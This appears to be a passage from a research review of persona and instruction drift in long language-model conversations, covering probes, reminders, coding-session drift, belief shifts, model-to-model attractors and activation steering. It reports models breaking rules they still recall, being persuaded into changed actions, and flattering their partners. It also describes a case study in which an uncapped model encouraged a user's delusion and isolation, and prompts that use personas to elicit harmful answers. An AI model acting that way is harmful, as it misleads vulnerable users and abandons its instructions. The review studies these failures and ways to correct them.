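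Low probe accuracy does not prove that a model has lost an instruction. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) trained probes to predict which ingredients a model would leave out of a dish. In the last layer, a linear probe was 9.0 percentage points less accurate than guessing from how often the model avoided each ingredient, and a nonlinear probe was only 1.0 point more accurate than guessing this way. Asking the model directly worked better than any of the probes.

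In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) tested whether models that break a rule have forgotten it. They gave seven models a lasting rule, such as answering in exactly three bullet points, and continued the conversation for up to 12 turns. They then split the conversation into two branches, giving the model its next task in one and asking it to restate the rule in the other. In 88.6% of the cases where the model broke the rule, it could still state it.

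This shows that the rule was usually still accessible, but not that the model was representing it while writing the bad answer. The instruction remains in the context, and a question about it may make the model attend to it. The result is also weak evidence about fading. The average success rate was 90.9% at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12, so most failures were not due to the length of the conversation. The published rates imply about 79 failures in 875 answers, 47 of them from Gemini-3.1-Pro. An answer could also count as a failure if it followed the rule but handled the user's latest request badly.

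The second test requires changing the hidden states. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to separate what a probe can decode from what drives behaviour, but it studies single instructions to answer truthfully or deceptively. Li and colleagues' chatbot experiments provide some evidence that recent messages outweigh the original instruction, since the model picked up the other speaker's instruction as it lost its own. However, Li and colleagues did not replace the recent messages while holding the conversation's length fixed.

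### When to repeat an instruction

Reminders are another way to test whether an instruction is still accessible. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Each of the 1,200 conversations had 14 turns. After every second turn, four language models rated the student's recent messages on a clinical questionnaire, from 0 (no symptoms) to 54.

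Some conversations received reminders at three fixed points, and others received one whenever the score had moved far enough from its first value. The reminder was either the full persona description or two sentences telling the model to remember the persona in its system prompt. In a further condition, a separate model compared the latest ratings with the first and wrote an instruction about the symptoms that had changed. The last column shows how much each method slowed the decline once reminders could take effect.

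| Reminder | First score | Last score | Decline slowed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Full persona, fixed times | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Short reminder, fixed times | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Full persona, after drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Short reminder, after drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Specific instruction, after drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Waiting for drift before sending a reminder had no clear overall advantage over a fixed schedule, even though it usually led to more reminders. By the time the score crossed the threshold, the persona had already slipped. The content of the reminder mattered more, but the 87% figure should be read with caution because the specific instructions were written from the same questionnaire that measured success. Besides reminding the model, they gave it new information about which items to correct.

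The short reminder is more useful for explaining the drift because it contains no description of the persona. If the models could no longer retrieve the original description, telling them to remember it should not have helped. The description was therefore still at least partly accessible, but the models may not have been using it, or other influences may have outweighed it. Leins and colleagues measured only behaviour, so their results do not show which explanation is right.

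The benefit did not last. Over intervals with a reminder, the score changed little on average, by −0.55 points for the short version and +0.82 for the full persona. Over intervals without one, it fell by about 5 points, although this average includes the steep drop before the first reminder. The researchers deleted each reminder after a single reply, so it could affect later replies only through that reply's text. In Xiang's experiments, earlier text was often enough to keep a model writing in the same language, but one reply in character was not enough to maintain the student's symptoms.

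## Behaviour in long sessions, measured from outside

Most popular models run on their developers' servers, so outside researchers can read the models' output but not their hidden states. They can still test these models in longer and more realistic sessions than most probing studies use.

### Coding sessions and a filler control

In Lu and colleagues' simulated conversations, coding kept models near the assistant end of the Assistant Axis. *ContextEcho* found that after real coding sessions, most of the models it tested answered personal questions less like a typical assistant.

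The researchers collected 57 sessions recorded with Claude Code and Codex CLI, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. They used one Claude Code session of 1,242 turns to compare 23 models from 10 organizations. At 12 points in the session, they copied the context, added a question to the copy, and discarded the copy after the reply, so that no question could affect a later one. The copied contexts were about 30,000 characters long, and later tests with complete contexts showed the same pattern.

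The five main questions were about the model as a programmer, including what its favourite language is and whether it ever tires of helping with bugs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated each reply from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like) without seeing the context. A reply that disclaims any personal preference scores 3, while one that simply picks Python because "the feedback loop is instant" scores 0.

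For comparison, the researchers replaced the session's text with meaningless filler of the same length, divided into the same turns.

drift gap = average score after filler − average score after the real session

Suppose a model scores 2.8 in an empty chat, any long context lowers the score by 0.3 points, and the content of a coding session lowers it by another 0.6. The model would score 2.5 after filler and 1.9 after the session. The difference between those two scores, 0.6, is the effect of the content, because length lowers both equally.

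This assumes that length has the same effect in both contexts and that filler has no effect of its own. In another comparison, real sessions scored 0.20 below filler and 0.68 below an empty context. Filler therefore seems to lower the score by almost 0.5, more than the sessions' content does.

The gap was at least 0.30 in 17 of the 23 models. The table shows a selection.

| Model | After filler | After the session | Drift gap |
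|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 0.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.47 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5 | 2.37 | 2.08 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |
| Command R7B | 2.35 | 2.50 | −0.15 |

A gap near zero can mean that a model stayed assistant-like, as Llama did, or that its score after filler was already so low that it had little room to fall. Opus 4.1 scored about as low after filler as Sonnet 4.5 did after the session. Newer models also vary widely, with gaps of 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6.

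As a control, the researchers asked 22 of the models five factual questions, such as the capital of France. The gap was zero for 21 of them and −0.20 for DeepSeek V3, which returned some empty replies. So the sessions did not make the models generally unreliable. But one-word answers reveal little about changes in manner, and the control cannot show whether the models' representations of facts shifted.

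The drift began early. Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after one agent step, and Sonnet 4.6 reached the same gap by step 25. Compaction, in which the agent's software replaces a long history with a summary, barely affected the gap. Across 169 compactions, it changed by an average of −0.03, within the ±0.08 that the researchers had decided in advance to count as no change. Shuffled text from the same session and text from unrelated sessions had almost the same effect as the real history. The models therefore seem to respond more to the kind of text in the context than to the session's particular events.

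The models may also be imitating Claude. All 23 read a transcript that Claude wrote, so the comparison doesn't show how each would drift in its own session.

The size of the effect also depends on the judge. In the test of Claude Sonnet 5 on all 57 sessions, the average gap was 0.17 with the main judge and −0.12 with another. The ranking of models varied less between judges. The researchers also found changes without using a judge. When they asked for a single command with no introduction, Sonnet 4.6's reply late in the main session was 13.8 times as long as after filler. They found no such effect when they asked for an exact output, such as one word.

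### Changed answers and changed actions

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, measured models' stated beliefs and their behaviour. A stated belief is the model's answer when asked for its position. Behaviour is the action it chooses, usually by calling a software tool, when each option implies a position. For example, a model might say it supports veganism, or it might book a vegan restaurant.

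They asked for both before and after adding context. In intentional contexts, another model tried to change the first model's views on moral dilemmas and safety questions, either in a debate or through ten rounds of persuasion. In non-intentional contexts, the model read political texts or did its own research on their authors and subjects, then answered questions on political issues.

The table shows the percentage of stated beliefs that changed, then the percentage of actions that changed. The persuasion figures are for arguments based on information.

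| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |
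| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |

A model's answers and actions did not always change together. Persuasion changed GPT-5's answers much more often than its actions, while Claude's actions changed more often than its answers. In conversations of two to ten rounds, answers shifted early, but actions kept changing as the conversation got longer.

Some of these shifts may be improvements. Claude often refused the safety questions, which made it more likely to persuade its partner that a request was harmful. The debates also assigned each model a side, so a model might keep arguing that side in a later answer.

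To test whether specific information caused the shifts, Geng and colleagues removed the sentences most closely related to each political question. Grok 4 still changed 90% of its answers after reading selected conservative texts with 200 sentences removed, the same share as with the full texts. They suggest that the texts' overall framing matters more than particular facts. However, the texts could be up to 80,000 words long, so much relevant material may have remained.

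An agent's actions can also change while its account of the situation stays the same. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) recorded 682 changes in agents' preferred actions. At least one of the agent's six reports about its current situation changed from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, in only 14 of these cases. This count misses changes from one wrong report to another.

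### Conversations between models

Models influence each other in conversations without a human. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* set up 20-turn debates on 20 topics, between either two copies of one model or two different models. An attractor here is a pattern that a model's conversations tend to settle into regardless of topic.

The researchers used a separate model, SBERT, to convert each message into an embedding of 384 numbers, then subtracted the average embedding for the topic. The resulting embeddings represent the written messages, not the hidden states of the models that wrote them, although the paper calls the result a latent space.

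When copies of the same model debated, their messages started out similar to those of other models and gradually diverged. To test whether each model had its own endpoint region, the researchers computed

separation = average squared distance to the nearest other model's endpoints / spread of the model's own endpoints

All eight models scored between 1.50 and 4.08. The paper treats any score above 1 as separation, but its formula cannot give a score below 1, even for identical models. Suppose two models each end half their debates at −1 and half at 1. The average squared distance between their endpoints is 2 and the spread is 1, so they score 2 despite having no separation. Four of the eight scored below 2. The better evidence is that selected debates ended in similar regions when the researchers repeated them, and that the pattern remained when neither model had a side to defend.

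When different models debated, the distance between their endpoints was on average 23.6% smaller than when each debated itself. The distance shrank by 68.0% when GPT-4o mini debated GPT-4.1 nano, but grew slightly when Grok 4.1 debated Gemini Flash. GPT-4.1 nano moved about 67% of the way towards its partner's usual endpoint, compared with 27% for Claude Haiku. Every model also moved a long way in other directions, so the results were not simply a blend of the two models' usual endpoints.

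Claude Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, and its partners began to do so too. Other models drew their partners towards flattery. Grok's messages could become similar in style to its opponent's even while it kept its position on the topic.

In 2025, Anthropic reported that copies of Claude Opus 4 in open-ended conversations with each other drifted into gratitude and spiritual language, a pattern it called "spiritual bliss". Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern in four of seven models. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek V4 Flash reached it within the first half of a 60-message dialogue. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not.

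After the dialogues, the six models that completed a survey described the world as safer and more alive on average, and most models with room to improve gave safer answers to harmful requests. The spiritual content may not explain the safer answers, since a dialogue about arithmetic also made DeepSeek harder to misuse. Lopez-Sola and colleagues leave open whether the survey answers reflect internal representations.

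### An agent that stopped speaking as Paul

Sometimes a change of identity has a much simpler cause. In February 2026, a personal agent named Paul, running on Claude Opus 4.5, answered its user's greeting by referring to Paul as someone else and denied that it could message the user on Discord. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, Fraile Navarro (2026) first suspected that repeated automated status checks had worn the persona away.

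But replaying such conversations with the persona description in the system prompt produced no failures in 46 attempts. The agent's software had sent that description only on the first turn of a session. On later turns, the conversation still included the agent's earlier replies as Paul, but the system prompt no longer included the description.

Fraile Navarro then tested both arrangements. None of 20 sessions failed when the description was present on every turn, but 37 of 40 failed when it was missing after the first turn, and a single status check was enough to cause a failure. When the earlier conversation was rich in Paul's character, all 20 sessions avoided visible confusion, so the earlier text could sometimes sustain the persona on its own.

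Normal conversation could hide the change. Fraile Navarro asked who was speaking after the user had corrected the agent and it seemed to recover. Only 1 of these 18 agents answered as Paul, compared with all 17 agents that still had the description. These figures use categories revised after the people and models scoring the replies disagreed, but the original categories gave a similar result (0 of 18 against 15 of 17).

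The original incident is very weak evidence by itself because it had no control and the first explanation, though plausible, was wrong. The experiments are much stronger evidence, though they cover only one model and one software setup. They show that a conversation can contain a persona without the model speaking as it. Fraile Navarro did not measure the hidden states, so the experiments do not show that Paul remained active in them. "I'm Claude" is also a reasonable answer from a model whose system prompt no longer mentions Paul.

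Compaction can remove instructions in a similar way. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, gave coding agents three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted about one rule, and by the tenth about two were missing. If an agent then breaks a missing rule, the omission can explain this without any drift in the agent's representation of the rule. Researchers should check what text the model received before looking for an internal cause.

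### Several explanations for one behaviour

Suppose a model's assistant persona contributes 2 to the log odds of a cautious reply, and the style of recent text contributes 1. The total is 3, which is a probability of 95%. If the persona's contribution falls to −2, the total falls to −1 and the probability to 27%. The same happens if the persona's contribution stays at 2 but the style's falls to −3. The replies would look equally drifted in both cases, but a good persona probe would detect a change only in the first.

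The coding results fit either case, but they are harder to explain by dilution alone, because the filler should dilute earlier text just as much. Lu and colleagues' stable readings do not settle the question, because they come from replies about code, while *ContextEcho* asked the kind of personal questions that tend to move models along the axis.

*ContextEcho* includes one internal test, on Qwen3-32B. Moving the model's hidden states back towards the assistant end of the axis restored the axis reading, but the score for its replies fell by 0.24. This counts against the idea that position on this axis alone explains the drift, but the researchers tested only one layer and did not check whether the intervention made the text less fluent.

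The belief shifts could come with reassigned truth readings, like those that Lampinen and colleagues found when a model argued two sides. They could also be changes in answers alone, as when a model repeats a false statement from its prompt. A single belief could explain why actions change later than answers. If each round adds 1 to the log odds of both, an answer that starts at −1.5 will change in the second round, and an action that starts at −4.5 will change in the fifth.

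Attractors may not require lasting internal change, because an exchange could settle into a pattern while each model responds to its partner's latest text in its usual way. A probe used in the Paul experiments would need to distinguish the speaker from a person under discussion, because one that detects mentions of Paul could give a high reading while the model speaks as Claude.

Qwen3-32B would be a good model for a direct comparison because it drifted in all 57 coding sessions and has a published Assistant Axis. Researchers could compare its axis readings for the same prewritten reply after a real session and after filler text.

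## Steering the same direction early and late

Neither probe readings nor replies show whether a model uses a direction. Steering can test this, because it changes the hidden state along the direction while the model runs. If the same change affects replies equally at the start of a conversation and twenty turns later, the model probably uses the direction in a similar way at both points. The few studies that have steered models through conversations got different results. The effect reversed after one dialogue, seemed to last in several other tests, and weakened by more than half in a ten-turn test.

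### A reversal after the chakra dialogue

Lampinen and colleagues fitted a new direction for their steering test by recording hidden states at the token just before the model's answer and training a regression to predict whether the correct answer was "Yes" or "No". They used the same training questions as for their main probe. They then pushed the hidden state towards "Yes" before Gemma answered questions about consciousness or chakras, once in an empty prompt and once after the full dialogue.

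In an empty prompt, the push generally made Gemma more likely to say yes, whatever the right answer was. The same push made it more likely to say no after the chakra dialogue, but still more likely to say yes after the consciousness dialogue. The researchers tested only the two ends of each dialogue, so the results do not show when the effect reversed or whether it first faded to zero.

The steering result is only weak evidence about the probe readings that reversed in the same dialogues. Those readings came from the "Yes" or "No" token, where the hidden state can no longer affect which answer the model gives. The steering test used an earlier token and a different direction. The readings for topic questions reversed in both dialogues, but the steering effect reversed in only one. To test the probed direction, researchers could change the hidden state at the answer token and then ask the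 model whether its answer was right.

A reversed effect does not prove that a direction's meaning has reversed, either. Suppose a coordinate *t* is positive when the model represents the claim in a question as true, and the log odds of answering yes are r·t. An assistant that answers honestly has r = 1, and one playing opposite day has r = −1. Adding 2 to *t* raises the log odds by 2 in the first case and lowers them by 2 in the second, although *t* represents the same thing in both. The chakra dialogue could have changed what the direction represents or how the model turns it into an answer, and we cannot tell which from the answers alone.

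### Activation capping

Activation capping, which Lu and colleagues designed for the Assistant Axis, changes a hidden state only when it is too far from the assistant end. The update is

h ← h − v·min(h·v − τ, 0)

where *v* is the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is a threshold. If h·v = −2 and τ = 1, the minimum is −3, so the hidden state gains 3v and its position rises to exactly 1. If h·v is already above 1, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. Despite the name, the method sets a floor.

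To choose τ, Lu and colleagues tried four percentiles of the positions of 912,000 samples in which the models answered questions as themselves or in character. The 25th percentile gave the best balance between reducing harm and preserving ability. It was also close to the default assistant's average position, so the cap probably changes some ordinary replies. Capping a single layer had little useful effect. The best settings capped layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama.

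On 1,100 prompts that used a persona to elicit harmful answers, capping reduced the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60%, which would lower a rate of 80% to about 32%. Scores hardly changed on four benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. However, Lu and colleagues chose the layers and threshold by comparing results on these same tests, so the figures may be somewhat optimistic.

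The evidence about long conversations comes from case studies in which the researchers replayed the user's messages word for word with capping on from the start. In one, a user became convinced that Qwen was conscious. Without capping, Qwen eventually called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind", even though the user had mentioned their family was worried. With capping, it discussed its own awareness more cautiously and did not encourage the delusion. In another, uncapped Qwen supported a distressed user's withdrawal from other people, while capped Qwen gently suggested contact with them.

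These cases suggest that the axis still affects replies late in a dialogue, but they do not isolate a late effect, because capping also changed the earlier replies. By the later turns, the model was continuing a different conversation. The axis readings have a similar problem because Lu and colleagues measured position at the middle layer, around layer 32 in Qwen, but capped layers 46 to 53. Changes to later layers cannot reach earlier ones, so capping could raise the middle-layer readings only by changing what the model wrote. A cleaner test would turn the cap on only after a conversation had drifted.

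Steering along the axis could have a clear effect late in a conversation even if the axis had changed meaning. Early on, steering towards the assistant end might stop the model from adopting another identity, while later it might mainly make the prose more explanatory. Either change could reduce harmful answers. In *ContextEcho*'s test after a coding session, steering towards the assistant end restored the axis reading but made the replies less assistant-like.

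### Steering that lasts

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski et al., 2026) compared a constant push with two methods that, like capping, act only on hidden states below a threshold. One moves these states to a target value beyond the threshold, and the other reflects them across the threshold. The table shows where each method puts a hidden state for a threshold of 1, a target of 3 and a constant push of 3.

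| Starting position | Capping | Move to target | Reflection | Constant push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 7 |

Herbster and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B a system prompt that made it conceal its failures or dismiss people's feelings, then steered it towards honesty or compassion. They chose the steering settings using single replies. The honesty test had 20 conversations of five turns, in which a simulated user asked about a different aspect of a failure each turn. The compassion test had 40 conversations of ten turns with a simulated user in distress. All three methods restored the trait throughout the conversations. But the constant push produced the most repetitive text, and in the compassion test the text became less coherent as the conversation went on. This may be because a constant push also moves hidden states that needed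 no correction (see the bottom row of the table).

A steering direction computed as a difference of class means can pick up incidental features of the examples, such as their topic or style, and steering then adds these to every reply. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) keep only the part of the difference that lies along directions in which the target concept varies more than other concepts do. To test this filtering, they built vectors from examples, about 90% of which shared a topic. The unfiltered vector had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the topic's direction, compared with 0.07 for the filtered one.

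They then steered Qwen3-8B towards each of five concepts through 20 turns of follow-up questions, using settings chosen on the first turn. They kept the direction fixed and scaled the steering vector in proportion to the norm of each hidden state. A language model judged whether each reply expressed the concept and whether it was fluent.

| Method | Concept and fluent, first turn | Concept and fluent, last turn |
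|---|---|---|
| Filtered vector | 93% | 80% |
| Difference of means | 36% | 10% |
| System prompt | 91% | 71% |

With the filtered vector, the share of replies that expressed the concept, fluently or not, rose from 95% to 98%, but the share that expressed it in poor prose rose from 2% to 18%. The difference of means failed mainly because the model fell into repetitive loops.

None of this shows that a vector is as strong in the last turn as in the first, because the model also reads its own earlier replies, which can sustain the concept. In Bigelow and colleagues' account, steering changes the prior and examples add evidence. Suppose the log odds of expressing a concept start at −2, steering adds 3, and each earlier reply that expresses the concept adds 0.5. In the first turn the total is 1, a probability of 73%. By the tenth turn, nine such replies have added 4.5. Even if steering no longer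 had any effect, the total would be 2.5, a probability of 92%.

### Weakening over ten turns

The clearest evidence that steering can weaken comes from *DIAL* (2026), which trains a small add-on network (an adapter) to steer a model towards whatever concept an instruction names. For each token, the adapter computes a direction and a threshold from the instruction, the current hidden state and the 16 most recent edited hidden states. It then raises the current hidden state to the threshold, much as capping does, and adjusts its length. *DIAL* trained the adapter only on single requests.

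The multi-turn test combined ten separate requests into one conversation and kept every reply in the context. The adapter steered every token. For comparison, an unsteered model received an instruction to express the concept in its first message, and later messages did not repeat the instruction. Two language models scored each reply from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed the concept.

| Method | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 10 |
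|---|---|---|---|
| Steering with the adapter | 1.55 | 1.13 | 0.69 |
| Instruction in the first message | 1.44 | 0.64 | 0.20 |

The score at turn 10 was 0.16 without either method. Some requests may suit a concept less well than others, so each request was also tested without the earlier conversation. Over turns 2 to 10, steered replies scored 0.65 lower in the conversation than when the same requests were given alone, so the choice of requests cannot explain the whole decline.

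Training on longer contexts removed much of the loss. For a second version of the adapter, half of the training requests came after one to four unrelated turns of conversation. This version's overall score, which combines concept, relevance and fluency, stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 over all ten turns, compared with 0.75 at turn 10 for the original adapter.

The model could therefore still respond to steering late in the conversation, and much of the weakening came from an adapter trained only on short contexts. As with a frozen and a refitted probe, the comparison doesn't show what changed, since the retrained adapter may use different directions, higher thresholds or both. An offset alone could have weakened the original adapter. Suppose a long context moves every hidden state 2 units along the steering direction, and the adapter still raises states only to a threshold of 1. A state that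 used to start at −2 now starts at 0, so steering adds 1 instead of 3, whether or not the concept is any more present in the reply.

A direction learned from single turns may therefore need testing, and perhaps refitting, before anyone uses it in later turns. But *DIAL* does not show how well a fixed vector would have worked, because its adapter computes a new direction for every token. Xenos and colleagues' fixed vectors also came from short examples and kept their concepts for 20 turns.

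The conversations may explain part of this difference. Xenos and colleagues asked follow-up questions that referred back to earlier replies, so a concept could carry over from turn to turn along with the subject, while the *DIAL* test made a separate request at each turn. Plain instructions also lost most of their effect much sooner in the *DIAL* test, although the two studies used different models and measures.

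### Comparing the tests

| Study | Direction | Steering in earlier turns | Result late in the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lampinen and colleagues | Fixed | No | Reversed after one dialogue, similar after another |
| Lu and colleagues | Fixed | Yes | Replies less harmful in the case studies |
| Herbster and colleagues | Fixed | Yes | Trait lasted; coherence fell with a constant push |
| Xenos and colleagues | Fixed | Yes | Concept lasted with a filtered vector; fluency fell |
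| *DIAL* | New for each token | Yes | Concept weakened |

Only Lampinen and colleagues left the earlier conversation unsteered, so only their test isolates the effect of steering at one late point. The other tests are closer to how a developer would use steering, but they combine its direct effect with the effect of the text the model has already written while being steered.

The effect of steering could also depend on what the direction represents. A vector for a subject or a style can work by making certain words more likely, which should have a similar effect in most contexts. A vector for "the correct answer is yes" affects the reply only through the rule the model uses to turn truth into an answer, and playing a role can change that rule. This might explain why the only reversal involved a truth-like direction. Honesty steering did last in Herbster and colleagues' test, but that test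 covered only five turns and used a different task, admitting a failure.

### The missing experiment

No study described here has tested one vector and one request at several depths of a conversation that stays on one topic. Researchers could write such a conversation with fixed replies, copy it after 0, 1, 5, 10 and 20 turns, and add the same request to each copy. The model would answer each copy with and without steering, and the steering would apply only to the final reply. The measure would be

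steering effect = log odds of the concept with steering − log odds without it

The subtraction removes what the conversation contributes by itself. Suppose that at the start, steering raises the share of replies with the concept from 50% to 88%, an effect of about 2 in log-odds. After 20 turns, it raises the share from 82% to 88%, an effect of about 0.5. The concept appears in 88% of steered replies both times, but the vector's effect has fallen by three-quarters. Conversely, if the conversation discourages the concept, the concept may disappear from the steered replies even though the effect is still 2.

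Repeating the test with neutral filler would show how much of any loss comes from length alone. Refitting the vector at each depth would help detect a rotation, as it does for probes. If even a refitted vector failed, the model might no longer use a single direction for the concept at that layer. A steering vector of fixed norm also has less influence on a hidden state with a larger norm, so the vector's size needs checking too.

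To test whether a direction's meaning had changed, researchers would need to measure more than one outcome. For the Assistant Axis, they could separately measure prose style, refusals and claims about identity. If steering late in the conversation changed style as much as steering early did but no longer affected identity, the direction's role would have changed even though it still had a strong effect. In the chakra dialogue, they could steer at every turn and fit a probe at the same token, just before the answer. This would show whether the probe's reading and the steering effect reverse together.
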